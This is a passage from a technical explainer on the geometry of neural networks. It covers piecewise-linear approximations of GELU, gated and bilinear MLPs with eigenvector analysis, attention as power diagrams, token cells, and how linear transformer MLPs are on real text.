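The number of linear pieces needed to approximate GELU depends heavily on the tolerance. A ReLU lowered by 0.085 has two pieces and stays within 0.085 of GELU. Keeping the error to at most 0.01 takes seven pieces, and keeping it to 0.0001 takes about 70. In general, the error of the best straight line grows with the square of the length it covers, so reducing the tolerance by a factor of 100 takes about ten times as many pieces.

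Each neuron with seven pieces has six parallel boundaries instead of one. The exclusive-or network therefore has 13 bands with GELU at a tolerance of 0.01 per neuron, compared with three with ReLU. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the GELU version has about 140. For 60 neurons over a plane, the maximum number of regions rises from 1,831 with ReLU to 64,081 with GELU at a tolerance of 0.01. These counts are only comparable between networks that use the same tolerance.

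Hu and colleagues developed the method for sigmoid and tanh, two older smooth activations, and say it extends easily to others. In their experiments, networks tended to overfit as the measure rose during training, and penalties on weight size slowed the rise.

Perrett, Wood and Brown (2023), in *A max-affine spline approximation of neural networks using the Legendre transform*, approximate a whole network at once instead of each neuron. They write each output as

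$$f(x) = \tfrac12\big(f(x) + c|x|^2\big) + \tfrac12\big(f(x) - c|x|^2\big).$$

If c is large enough, the first bracket is convex and the second is concave. We can then replace the convex part with the maximum of its tangent planes at the training inputs, and the concave part with the minimum of its tangent planes at the same points. The resulting function is piecewise affine and equals the network's output at the training inputs.

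They tested it on networks trained on MNIST, mostly with sigmoid activations. With 60,000 planes in each part, test accuracy fell by between 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points, for example from 98.1% to 97.7% in a network with one hidden layer of 200 neurons.

But the regions of this approximation partly reflect the data. At an input x, the convex part uses the training input $x_i$ for which the network's tangent plane at $x_i$, evaluated at x, minus $c|x - x_i|^2$, is largest. When c is large, this is usually the training input nearest to x, so the approximation uses the network's tangent plane there. It has one plane per training example, however simple the network is. Perrett and colleagues reduced this number by clustering the planes, and checked how many clusters they needed to keep the accuracy. A convolutional network needed about ten times as many as the others, which they take as a sign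 that its function is more complex.

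## Gated MLPs: quadratic pieces instead of linear ones

In most current language models, each hidden unit of the MLP multiplies two linear functions of the input. This product is quadratic, so these units would not be piecewise linear even with a ReLU activation.

### The family of gated MLPs

A gated MLP has three weight matrices instead of two. The gate matrix and the up matrix both read the residual stream, and the down matrix writes the result back:

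$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,\bigl(G(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\bigr).$$

The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry, and G is the gate function. A hidden unit with gate weights w and up weights u outputs G(w·x)(u·x). *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) defines the versions by their gate functions:

| Layer | Gate function G(z) |
|---|---|
| GLU (gated linear unit) | σ(z) |
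| ReGLU | max(0, z) |
| GEGLU | GELU(z) |
| SwiGLU | SiLU(z) |
| Bilinear | z |

Dauphin and colleagues introduced GLU in 2016 and also suggested the bilinear version. Shazeer left out the biases in the transformer versions, and the Llama models also omit them.

The gated MLPs in Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Mistral are SwiGLU layers. DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2 also use SwiGLU, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). GEGLU is less common, but Google's Gemma uses it. Shi and Fu (2026) work with blocks of both types in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*.

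Gated MLPs usually have about two thirds as many hidden units as ordinary ones, which keeps the number of weights about the same. With a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, 2,667 gated units and 4,000 ordinary ones each have about eight million weights.

### Flat boundaries, curved functions

A ReGLU unit without biases computes

$$h(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x).$$

A ReLU-gated unit switches at the flat boundary w·x = 0, as a ReLU neuron does. Its output is zero where w·x ≤ 0 and (w·x)(u·x), which is quadratic in x, where w·x > 0. For example, with w = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), the unit outputs 0 for x₁ ≤ 0 and x₁x₂ for x₁ > 0.

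The function is continuous because the gate is zero at the boundary. When an input crosses the boundary, the unit's gradient changes by (u·x)w. If p is the unit's column of the down matrix, the layer's Jacobian changes by (u·x)pwᵀ, a rank-one matrix, as in a ReLU network. In a single ReLU layer this change is the same all along the boundary, but here it is proportional to u·x, so it is zero where u·x = 0. In the example, the kink gets sharper further from the origin, and its direction reverses where x₂ changes sign.

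A ReGLU layer therefore divides its inputs exactly as a ReLU layer with the same gate weights would, and it computes a quadratic function in each region. Without biases, all boundaries pass through the origin, so the regions are cones. Sixty gates then cut a plane into at most 120 wedges, compared with at most 1,831 regions for sixty neurons with biases.

The next layer's boundaries are curved. Two ReGLU units can compute a square, because ReLU(x₁)x₁ + ReLU(−x₁)(−x₁) = x₁². Suppose the first layer uses them to add −x₁² to the second coordinate of the residual stream, which then holds (x₁, x₂ − x₁²). A second-layer gate whose input is the second coordinate is on where x₂ > x₁², so its boundary is a parabola. The set of inputs where the gate is off is not convex, because it contains (−1, 1) and (1, 1) but not their midpoint (0, 1). Therefore, the result that every activation region is convex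 holds only for the first layer.

If the second-layer unit's up weights also select the same coordinate, the unit outputs (x₂ − x₁²)² where it is on, a polynomial of degree four. Leaving aside attention and layer normalisation, each further layer multiplies two polynomials from the layer before, so the degree can double each time and reach 2ᴸ after L layers, or 1,024 after ten.

SwiGLU blurs these quadratic pieces the way SiLU blurs the linear pieces of ReLU, but the blur is harder to bound. A SwiGLU unit differs from the ReGLU unit with the same weights by the gap between SiLU and ReLU times the size of u·x. That gap never exceeds 0.28, so when u·x = 10 the two units can differ by up to 2.8.

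### The part that every gate shares

SiLU, GELU and ReLU all satisfy G(z) − G(−z) = z. For SiLU,

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(z) - \mathrm{SiLU}(-z) = z\,\sigma(z) + z\,\sigma(-z) = z,$$

because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1. The same holds for GELU, because Φ(z) + Φ(−z) = 1. For ReLU, one of the two terms is always zero and the other gives z.

Now take a gated unit without biases, h(x) = G(w·x)(u·x), and add its outputs at x and −x. Reversing the input also reverses u·x, so

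$$h(x) + h(-x) = \bigl(G(w\cdot x) - G(-w\cdot x)\bigr)(u \cdot x) = (w\cdot x)(u \cdot x).$$

Any function h is the sum of an even part, ½(h(x) + h(−x)), which stays the same when x changes sign, and an odd part, ½(h(x) − h(−x)), which changes sign too. The even part of a gated unit is ½(w·x)(u·x) for all three gates, so the choice of gate affects only the odd part.

The table checks this for w·x = 1 and u·x = 2, where the even part should be 1. The last row uses z/2 as the gate.

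| Gate | h(x) | h(−x) | Even part | Odd part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GELU | 1.683 | 0.317 | 1 | 0.683 |
| SiLU | 1.462 | 0.538 | 1 | 0.462 |
| z/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Shi and Fu derive this split for a whole SwiGLU layer and note that GELU has the same symmetry. Negating a unit's gate weights flips the sign of its even part and leaves its odd part unchanged.

The identity fails for the original GLU, since σ(z) − σ(−z) is not z, but it holds for the swish function zσ(ηz) at every sharpness η. At sharpness zero, swish is z/2 and the unit becomes a plain product, as Liu and Zhou (2026) point out in *Ghost in the Kernel*. Lowering the sharpness from 1 to 0 with the weights fixed therefore removes the odd part of a SwiGLU layer and leaves the even part unchanged.

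The even part of a gated layer is a bilinear layer with its output halved. In a SwiGLU unit, the odd part is tanh(|w·x|/2) times the size of the even part, where w·x is the gate's pre-activation. This ratio is 0.46 when the pre-activation has magnitude 1 and 0.96 when it has magnitude 4. A method that uses only the quadratic form would miss a large part of what the unit does unless its pre-activations are mostly small.

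The identity also shows that gated layers can compute any bilinear layer exactly, with twice as many units. One unit has weights w and u, its partner has −w and −u, and their outputs add up to (w·x)(u·x). A SwiGLU layer needs only one such pair to compute exclusive-or exactly. With w = u = (1, −1), the pair outputs (x₁ − x₂)², which is 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and 1 at the other two corners. The earlier exclusive-or network gave 0.54 at (0, 0) when SiLU replaced ReLU.

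### Bilinear layers and their eigenvectors

A bilinear layer has no switches. It computes one quadratic function on its whole input space, so its region count is 1 however complicated the function is. Sharkey, who had worked on the polytope lens, suggested in 2023 that such layers would be easier to interpret. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) split these layers into eigenvector features, and *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) developed the method further.

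To see how it works, choose a direction q in the output space. It could be the direction that raises the score of one class. Hidden unit i has gate weights wᵢ, up weights uᵢ and column pᵢ in the down matrix, so the layer's output along q is

$$q \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i (q \cdot p_i)(w_i \cdot x)(u_i \cdot x) = x^\top Q\,x, \qquad Q = \sum_i \frac{q \cdot p_i}{2}\,\bigl(w_i u_i^\top + u_i w_i^\top\bigr).$$

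Entry (j, k) of Q gives the effect of inputs j and k together. Q is symmetric because x multiplies it on both sides, so any antisymmetric part would cancel. Stacking the matrices for all output coordinates gives a third-order tensor, with one index for the output and two for the inputs. With 512 inputs and outputs, the tensor has about 134 million entries, but in a layer with 2,048 hidden units, about three million weights determine all of them.

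A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors of length 1, $v_1, v_2, \dots$, with real eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, so

$$x^\top Q\,x = \sum_k \lambda_k\,(v_k \cdot x)^2.$$

The output along q is now a sum of terms that each depend on one direction of the input. If only a few eigenvalues are large, a few directions give a good approximation.

A single bilinear unit computes exclusive-or, with w = u = (1, −1). Its matrix is

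$$Q = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalue 2 for the direction (1, −1)/√2 and eigenvalue 0 for (1, 1)/√2. The output is 2·((x₁ − x₂)/√2)² = (x₁ − x₂)². Because the reading is squared, (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same output from opposite sides. Every eigenvector term behaves like this: it responds equally to a pattern and to its negative.

Biases fit the same framework if we add a constant 1 to the input vector. Without them, a bilinear layer can only compute weighted sums of products of input pairs, so it has to approximate linear effects with quadratic ones. Pearce and colleagues found that leaving out biases mattered in some toy tasks but not in real ones.

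### Experiments on digits and text

Pearce and colleagues trained digit classifiers with one bilinear layer on MNIST and used each digit's output direction as q. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors responded to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two responded to the bottom of the digit. The top eigenvectors from separate training runs had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%.

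They also built masks from the eigenvectors, without running the network, and added them to the images. The masks for the digit 3 reduced accuracy much more than shuffled copies did, and pushed the network's answers towards 3. This is better evidence than the pictures alone, because it shows that the eigenvectors can be used to predict how the network behaves on changed inputs.

When the network was trained without added noise, though, the eigenvectors were concentrated on a few outlying pixels near the edge of the image instead of forming clear pictures. Chu and colleagues similarly found that the exact weights of ReLU regions became readable only after they constrained the network's training.

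Pearce and colleagues also tested their method on a task with a known answer, taken from a public challenge to work out the rule that a digit classifier had learned. The rule was to answer "true" if the image resembled one particular picture of a 1 or its negative. They could not apply their method to the original network, so they trained a bilinear one on the same task. One large eigenvector matched the target picture and was enough to do the task. But this rule suits the method unusually well, since a squared reading treats a picture and its negative alike.

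Their language experiments used transformers with bilinear MLPs and sparse autoencoders on the inputs and outputs of an MLP. In a six-layer model trained on simple stories, they examined an output feature that responds to words like "not" and promotes words like "good". Its matrix had one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66. Such a pair is what a product of two different readings produces. If a and b are perpendicular directions of length 1, then

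$$(a \cdot x)(b \cdot x) = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{a+b}{\sqrt2} \cdot x\right)^2 - \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{a-b}{\sqrt2} \cdot x\right)^2.$$

An input along a alone activates both terms equally and they cancel, so the output is nonzero only when the input has components along both a and b. In the model, one direction represents negation and the other negative sentiment, so the feature activates when both are present, as in "not bad".

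The approximation from these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, and 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this circuit. Across many features in three models, most two-eigenvector approximations had a correlation above 0.75 with the feature's activation on active inputs. A correlation of 0.75 accounts for about 56% of the variance, so the approximations capture the broad pattern but leave a lot out.

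The result also depends on the autoencoder. When Pearce and colleagues trained autoencoders for up to 16 times as long, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The method analyzes the MLP's weights without any data, but in deep models it still needs data to find meaningful output directions. An eigenvector also isn't guaranteed to have a single meaning, especially since eigenvectors have to be perpendicular and the directions that represent concepts don't.

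### What bilinear layers cost

Pearce and colleagues compared the losses of small language models with about 30 million parameters, trained on the same simple stories. Lower is better.

| Comparison | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of epochs | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss in 6% fewer epochs. But each epoch took less time with the bilinear model, so the difference nearly disappeared with equal training time. The bilinear model's speed matters more to a developer who is short of computing time than to one who is short of data.

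They also converted an existing 1.1-billion-parameter model, TinyLlama, by lowering the sharpness of its gates from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens and then training for another 280 million. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than in a copy that kept its gates and received the same additional training, and the gap was still shrinking. By the identity above, lowering the sharpness removes only the odd part of each MLP. The small increase in loss doesn't show that the odd part was unimportant in the original model, because the weights had 400 million tokens to adapt.

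No one has shown that this change would have as little downside in the largest models. In a trained SwiGLU model that won't be retrained, the eigenvector method still applies exactly to the even part of each MLP, but it does not explain the odd part.

### A GELU unit has no SwiGLU equivalent

Yang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization*, give a simple argument that a change of weights can't carry results about GELU networks over to SwiGLU models, at least not unit by unit. Along a ray x = tv with w·v positive, a GELU unit grows in proportion to t, while a SwiGLU unit without biases grows like t² unless its up reading u·v is zero. For the two units to agree everywhere, u·v would have to be zero for every direction v that opens the gate. This requires one of the weight vectors to be zero, which makes the unit's output zero everywhere.

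A bias in the up branch, which the Llama design lacks, would solve most of the problem. If the up weights are zero and the bias is 1/1.702, the up branch always outputs 1/1.702. With gate weights of 1.702w, the unit then computes aσ(1.702a) for a = w·x, which is within about 0.01 to 0.02 of GELU(a).

Yang and colleagues limit their claim to single units because the t² terms of several SwiGLU units could cancel. The even-part identity also covers layers with several units. The even part of a SwiGLU layer without biases is a quadratic form, so along any ray it is a constant times t². The even part of a GELU unit is a(Φ(a) − ½), which grows like |a|/2. These can't be equal, so no SwiGLU layer without biases, of any width, can reproduce a single GELU unit exactly.

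### Gate signs as codes

For a ReGLU layer, the signs of the gate pre-activations form a code that determines exactly which quadratic function applies, just as a ReLU layer's code determines which affine function applies. But the code gives less information about each unit's contribution. A ReLU neuron that is on always adds a positive multiple of its output weights to the output. A gated unit that is on adds a positive multiple when u·x is positive and a negative multiple when u·x is negative. Two inputs can therefore share a gate code even though every active unit contributes in opposite directions for them.

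Hamming distance also becomes less reliable. In the ReGLU pair that computes (x₁ − x₂)², the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) have codes 10 and 01, which differ in every entry, but the layer applies the same formula to both.

Adding the sign of u·x as a second bit for each unit would record whether an active unit's output is positive or negative. The same quadratic applies on both sides of u·x = 0, so the extra bit would not mark a change of formula. A researcher who clusters inputs by meaning may still prefer the longer code, but the gate signs alone determine which formula applies.

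In SwiGLU, the sign of the gate pre-activation is an even weaker guide to how much a unit contributes. A unit with a gate pre-activation of −1.28 has a gate value of −0.28, so if u·x = 10 it still contributes −2.8 times its output weights. An ungated SiLU neuron with a negative pre-activation can contribute at most 0.28 times its output weights in magnitude.

The closest evidence from large models comes from *Prox*, which tested which hidden units a SwiGLU model can skip for a given input. Choosing units by the size of the gate value alone, or of the up reading alone, misranked the important ones. Choosing them by the size of the product worked much better. Keeping only the 30% of units with the largest products in each MLP raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by less than 3% in most of the models tested.

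Whether a large positive pre-activation means "on" depends on the gate. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) compares SwiGLU with MemGLU, whose gate rises to a peak and then falls. In trained SwiGLU models, suppressing large positive gate values made performance worse. But models trained with MemGLU from the start performed almost the same as SwiGLU models, 0.111% better at a scale of 9M and 0.122% worse at 30M. These models are very small, but they show that a gated MLP can work well when a large positive pre-activation closes the gate. A binary sign code would label those closed units as open.

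For SwiGLU models, gate signs are therefore reasonable rough labels for finding similar inputs, but not a good description of what the MLP does with them. Nobody seems to have repeated Black and colleagues' clustering of GPT-2 codes on a SwiGLU model. Comparing clusters based on the gate signs, on the signs of both the gate and the value it multiplies, and on their products would show how much meaning the gate signs carry alone.

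## Regions inside a whole transformer

Even in a transformer with ReLU MLPs, linear regions are exact only for a single MLP at a single token position, treated as a function of its normalised input vector. That function is a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so everything the earlier sections proved about such networks applies to it. The MLP's output is not exactly piecewise linear as a function of anything earlier, such as the residual stream before normalisation or the token embeddings.

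### What normalisation and attention break

Most current transformers normalise the residual stream before each MLP. RMSNorm, the version in the Llama models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so every output has the same length (up to a learned scale for each entry). Dividing by a length is not an affine operation. If a neuron has weights w and bias b, and x is the residual vector with d entries, the neuron switches where

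$$w \cdot x = -\frac{b\,|x|}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Without a bias this is still a hyperplane. With one, it is a cone around the direction of w.

If we put RMSNorm in front of the exclusive-or network, every input reaches the hidden layer with length √2, and h₂ is on for inputs that point within 60 degrees of the direction (1, 1). It is off in the other 240 degrees, which do not form a convex set. Where h₂ is on, it outputs √2·s/|x| − 1, which isn't affine in x.

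Attention causes two more problems. At each position, an attention head computes a query vector q, and every position that it can read supplies a key k and a value v. The score of a position is q·k. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1,

$$p_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{q \cdot k_l/\tau}},$$

and the head outputs the average of the values with these weights. The number τ is called the temperature, and in a standard transformer it is the square root of the query's dimension. Softmax is smooth, so it has no linear pieces. The scores also multiply two vectors that both depend on the text, and that problem would remain even if the head simply picked the position with the highest score.

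For example, suppose a head uses the residual vectors as queries and keys. A position with vector x can attend to itself, with score x·x, or to another position with a fixed vector y, with score x·y. It gives itself more weight when |x|² > x·y, or equivalently when |x − y/2| > |y|/2. The boundary is a sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to y.

One can still get a linear map for a single input by freezing the attention weights, gates and normalisation factors at their values for that input. Golden (2025) did this for models up to Llama 3.3 70B in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*. The map reproduces the output only at that input, not at nearby ones.

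### Attention with a single winner

Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, recover exact regions by changing the question. They hold the keys fixed, let one query vary, and lower the temperature towards zero. All the weight then goes to the key with the highest score, and since

$$|q - k_j|^2 - |k_j|^2 = |q|^2 - 2\,q \cdot k_j,$$

the winner is the key with the smallest value on the left. The keys therefore cut the query space into a power diagram, as the weights of a ReLU layer do for its inputs. Each key is the centre of its own cell, and its constant is its squared length.

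Some keys have no cell because they never score highest on their own for any query. For example, among the keys (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, −2) and (0, 0), the last always scores 0, and at least one of the others scores more for every non-zero query. In general, a key strictly inside the polytope spanned by the other keys has no cell. The cells are cones, because multiplying a query by a positive number doesn't change the order of the scores.

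Inside a cell, the head outputs the same value vector for every query, and at the boundary it jumps to another, whereas a ReLU layer's output is continuous. Su and Liu let the values grow exponentially as the temperature falls so that they can describe the output with tropical rational functions. They present this as a mathematical device, not as a description of a standard transformer.

With several heads, a region is a set of queries over which each head's winning token stays the same. H heads over N tokens have at most $N^H$ combinations of winners. For eight heads and 512 tokens this is about 5 × 10²¹, compared with 512 for one head. The maximum number of regions can be much lower when the residual stream has few dimensions. In two dimensions, each head divides the plane into wedges separated by at most N rays, so eight heads over six tokens make at most 48 wedges, although there are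 about 1.7 million combinations of winners.

For L blocks, each with attention and a ReLU MLP, Su and Liu prove that the largest possible number of regions grows with the length of the context like

$$N^{\min(H,\;d-1)\,L},$$

where d is the dimension of the residual stream and everything except N stays fixed. The lower bound uses a folding construction, so the earlier caution about ReLU networks applies here too: hand-built weights reach the limit, and nothing suggests that trained ones come near it. The theorem also leaves out normalisation and keeps the context's keys fixed. If the keys vary with the input, Su and Liu note, the boundaries become quadratic in general, like the sphere above.

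Part of the diagram survives at ordinary temperatures. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the key with the largest weight is the same at every temperature and the cells don't move. The output is another matter. Let δ be the gap between the winner's score and the next one, and D the largest distance between the winner's value and any other value. Su and Liu prove that the head's output is within

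$$D\,(N-1)\,e^{-\delta/\tau}$$

of the winner's value. With 1,000 tokens, guaranteeing an error below 1% of D takes a gap δ/τ of about 11.5. If a head puts weight 0.3 on its top token and spreads the rest over a dozen others, the cell correctly identifies the top token, but 70% of the output comes from elsewhere.

### A cell for every token

At the output end of the transformer, each region belongs to a token. The unembedding gives token j the score $W_j \cdot z + b_j$ for a final hidden vector z, and token j's cell is the set of z for which its score is highest. Ma and Wolfinger treat these cells as concepts. By the same algebra as for keys, the cells form a power diagram with centres $W_j/2$ and constants $b_j + |W_j|^2/4$. A category such as "pet" is a union of these cells.

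These labels are exact, but they describe the next token. If a passage is about dogs and its next word is "the", its final vector lies in the cell for "the".

Their first test used a linear classifier to separate words for animals from words for plants, and words for events from words for mental activities. It compared three ways to represent a word, one of which was the centre and constant of its cell. In the language model Phi-2, the cell representation had the lowest error rate on both tasks. For animals and plants its error rate was 11.1%, against 12.1% and 14.5% for the other two. These differences are small, since the standard deviation over 500 random samples of words was about five percentage points. In Gemma-2-2B, one of the other representations did better than the cell representation on animals and plants (8.7% against 10.8%).

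The second test asked whether the diagram records that "animal" is more general than "dog". Ma and Wolfinger say that token j dominates token i if j's constant minus i's constant exceeds the squared distance between their centres. For an unembedding without biases, this simplifies to

$$W_j \cdot W_i > |W_i|^2,$$

which means that a hidden vector equal to $W_i$ scores higher for j than for i itself. The test compares a category word's domination score for each of its members with its average score for random tokens. In Phi-2, the members scored higher in 59% to 88% of cases, depending on the category. Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, reached over 90% for animals and plants but only 56% for events and 45% for mental activities. Random tokens gave about 54%, so the last category did worse than chance.

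To label hidden vectors in earlier layers, Ma and Wolfinger use the fact that an attention head is a linear map when the context has only one token, because that token gets weight 1. A transformer with ReLU MLPs and no normalisation is then piecewise linear in the token's vector. For a longer prompt, they treat the contributions from other positions as moving the hidden vector from one region of this single-token network to another. Geometric Lens takes a hidden vector from some layer, runs it through the remaining layers with every attention head attending only to the vector's own position, and reads off the most likely token.

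On the prompt "The capital of France is", Geometric Lens applied to Phi-2 gives "Paris" without a leading space as the top token in layers 20 to 25, and then the correct form with a space. Logit Lens and Patchscopes don't show this intermediate stage. Logit Lens applies the unembedding directly to the hidden vector, and Patchscopes inserts the vector into a different prompt and reads the continuation.

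Ma and Wolfinger then used prompts that mislead the model. One says that Marseille and Lyon have swapped names in a fictional world and asks which city the Louvre is in. The answer is still Paris, but most models name Marseille or Lyon. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over three sets of such prompts, when each method reads layer 20.

| Model | Model's own answer | Logit Lens | Patchscopes | Geometric Lens |
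|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0% | 7% | 31% | 45% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12% | 25% | 25% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 19% | 24% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 9% | 2% | 26% |

Geometric Lens did best in every model. This is evidence that the middle layers at least sometimes hold a correct answer that later attention overrides, and that cutting off that attention helps to read it. It is weaker evidence for regions, because the method never computes one. It runs the model's own smooth activations forward, and the procedure does not depend on the idea of polytopes.

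Ma and Wolfinger label a hidden region with the token that its vectors lead to, but vectors in one linear region can lead to different tokens, just as the middle band of the exclusive-or network contains both "yes" and "no" inputs. The label therefore belongs to the vector rather than to the whole region, unless one also cuts each region along the boundaries between token cells. For models with GELU or SwiGLU, the regions also depend on the choice of piecewise-linear approximation. Ma and Wolfinger haven't yet tested whether moving a vector into a chosen region steers the model.

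### Massive activations and nearby boundaries

In language models, a few entries of the residual stream, typically fewer than ten, can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. These massive activations often occur at the first token or at punctuation, and their values are nearly the same regardless of the text. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* argues that they cause region migration, which Humayun and colleagues described as the movement of region boundaries away from the data late in training.

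The argument uses the distance from an activation vector x to a neuron's boundary, |w·x + b|/|w|. If entry k of x is huge, the term $w_k x_k$ dominates the pre-activation and the boundary is far away. The theorem requires that $w_k$ not be too small for any neuron in the layer. In a 768-dimensional residual stream, a neuron with evenly spread weights has a $w_k$ of about 1/28 of the length of w, so $x_k$ must be at least 28 times the length of the rest of the vector. For neurons with smaller weights on that entry, $x_k$ must be even larger.

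The paper tested the effect by setting the largest activations to zero and comparing this with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen activations. "Consistency" is the share of predictions that stay the same after an adversarial change to the input. Local complexity counts the boundaries near each input.

| Model | Change | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT, Shakespeare | None | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
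| | Top 4 zeroed | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| | Random 4 zeroed | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia-160M | None | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| | Top 6 zeroed | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| | Random 6 zeroed | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

Removing the massive activations brings boundaries closer, but it also cuts accuracy by half or more. Earlier work cited in the paper found that zeroing them badly damages a model, while replacing them with their average values does almost no harm. They seem to act as constants that the rest of the network relies on. Zeroing them puts the network in a state it never normally reaches, so the closer boundaries could be part of the general damage. Replacing them with their averages would be a fairer test of whether the boundaries depend on the activations' size.

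Normalisation fixes the length of the vector that an MLP receives, so a massive entry shrinks all the other entries instead of lengthening the vector. Different tokens with the same massive entry therefore give the MLP almost the same input and would tend to share an activation pattern. This argument doesn't apply to most of the text, where no massive activation occurs.

### How linear MLPs are on real text

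*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) measures how far trained MLPs depart from a single affine map on text. Whipp recorded the inputs and outputs of every MLP in three small models on Wikipedia text and, for each one, computed the affine map that best predicts the outputs from the inputs. R² measures the share of the outputs' variance that the map explains on held-out tokens. Whipp also replaced each MLP with its map and measured the rise in perplexity.

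All three models have 12 blocks and a 768-dimensional residual stream. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m use GELU, and llama-160m uses SwiGLU.

| Model | Block | R² of the affine map | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1st | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2 | 2nd | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| Pythia-160m | 1st | 0.92 | 52 |
| Pythia-160m | 2nd | 0.45 | 63 |
| llama-160m | 1st | 0.96 | 76 |
| llama-160m | 2nd | 0.47 | 19 |
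| llama-160m | 4th | 0.98 | 40 |

For scale, GPT-2's perplexity was about 64 before any change and llama-160m's about 41. The second blocks of GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same size and activation function, but one is 95% linear by this measure and the other 45%. Within GPT-2, R² is 0.996 in the third block and 0.22 in the ninth. Each model's profile was much the same on a novel and on a book of mathematical puzzles, so Whipp concludes that it comes from training, not the architecture.

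A linear layer trained by gradient descent for 3,000 steps reached an R² of only 0.25 on the GPT-2 block where the exact solution reaches 0.95. Gradient descent is very slow here because the inputs vary far more in some directions than in others. A researcher who stopped at 0.25 would have concluded that the block is strongly nonlinear.

Whipp also tested whether products of input features explain what the affine map misses, by adding a layer with 16 products. The median gain in R² was below 0.01, even though llama-160m's MLPs multiply two linear functions of the input. This is consistent with the quadratic part of gated MLPs described in the previous section, because that part can be a sum of as many products as the layer has hidden units (3,072 here), and 16 products may capture very little of it.

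*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) studies larger models. Replacing a single MLP of GPT-2 Large with an affine map raised perplexity by 0.4% to 3.7%, depending on the layer. In Pythia-2.8B, the smallest increase was 1.9%, but replacing the first MLP raised perplexity by 513%.

Balogh then used a small classifier, with one weight per dimension of the residual stream plus a bias, to choose between the affine map and the full MLP for each token. In GPT-2 Medium it sent about 40% of tokens past the MLP on average. Depending on the layer, it could send between 25% and 56% of tokens past the MLP while raising perplexity by less than 1%. The classifier is poor at predicting which tokens need the MLP, with an AUC between 0.54 and 0.61, where guessing gives 0.5. It still works because the choice barely affects the loss on most tokens. In the layer that Balogh labels 12, the median increase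 in a token's loss was 0.003, but for one token in 20 it was at least 0.45.

Whether a token needs the MLP depends on more than the word itself. Balogh listed 221 tokens that needed it on one set of Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 that appeared in a second set, fewer than a third still needed it. Balogh also grouped the MLP's inputs into 20 clusters, and the affine map wasn't consistently good or bad in any of them.

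Balogh also replaced four middle MLPs with fixed affine maps and continued training the rest of the model, which lowered perplexity by 10.2%. Balogh takes this as confirmation that the MLPs had been harmful, but continued training with all MLPs in place lowered perplexity by 14.8%. Only a version that mixed the affine maps with the original MLPs did better, lowering it by 17.3%.

### Why a good linear fit doesn't mean few regions

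If all of a ReLU MLP's inputs lay in one region, the affine fit would be perfect. But a perfect fit doesn't imply that the inputs share a region, and a better fit doesn't imply fewer regions. The exclusive-or network has only three regions, but the best affine fit on its four corners is the constant ½, with an R² of 0.

The opposite case, a nearly affine function with very many regions, is more relevant to language models. Suppose the pre-activation z of one ReLU neuron follows a standard normal distribution. The neuron is on for half of the inputs, yet the best affine fit to its output, z/2 + 0.4, explains 73% of the variance. If we sum the outputs of 3,072 such neurons whose pre-activations are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.1 between any two, the R² rises to 97%, because the linear parts of their outputs reinforce each other and the nonlinear parts mostly average out. Two random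 inputs still differ in the state of about 1,536 neurons, and practically every input lies in its own region. Balogh suggests a similar averaging over thousands of hidden units as one reason why trained MLPs are so close to linear.

R² also gives the most weight to the directions in which the output varies most. GPT-2's third block has an R² of 0.996, but Whipp found that a single direction accounts for at least 90% of that fit. The affine map explains only 16% of the variance in the median output coordinate. In Pythia-160m's first block, by contrast, the overall R² is 0.92, the median coordinate's is 0.89, and the fit uses 376 directions. A high R² can therefore come from a block that is close to affine in nearly every coordinate or from one that is affine mainly in a single high-variance direction.

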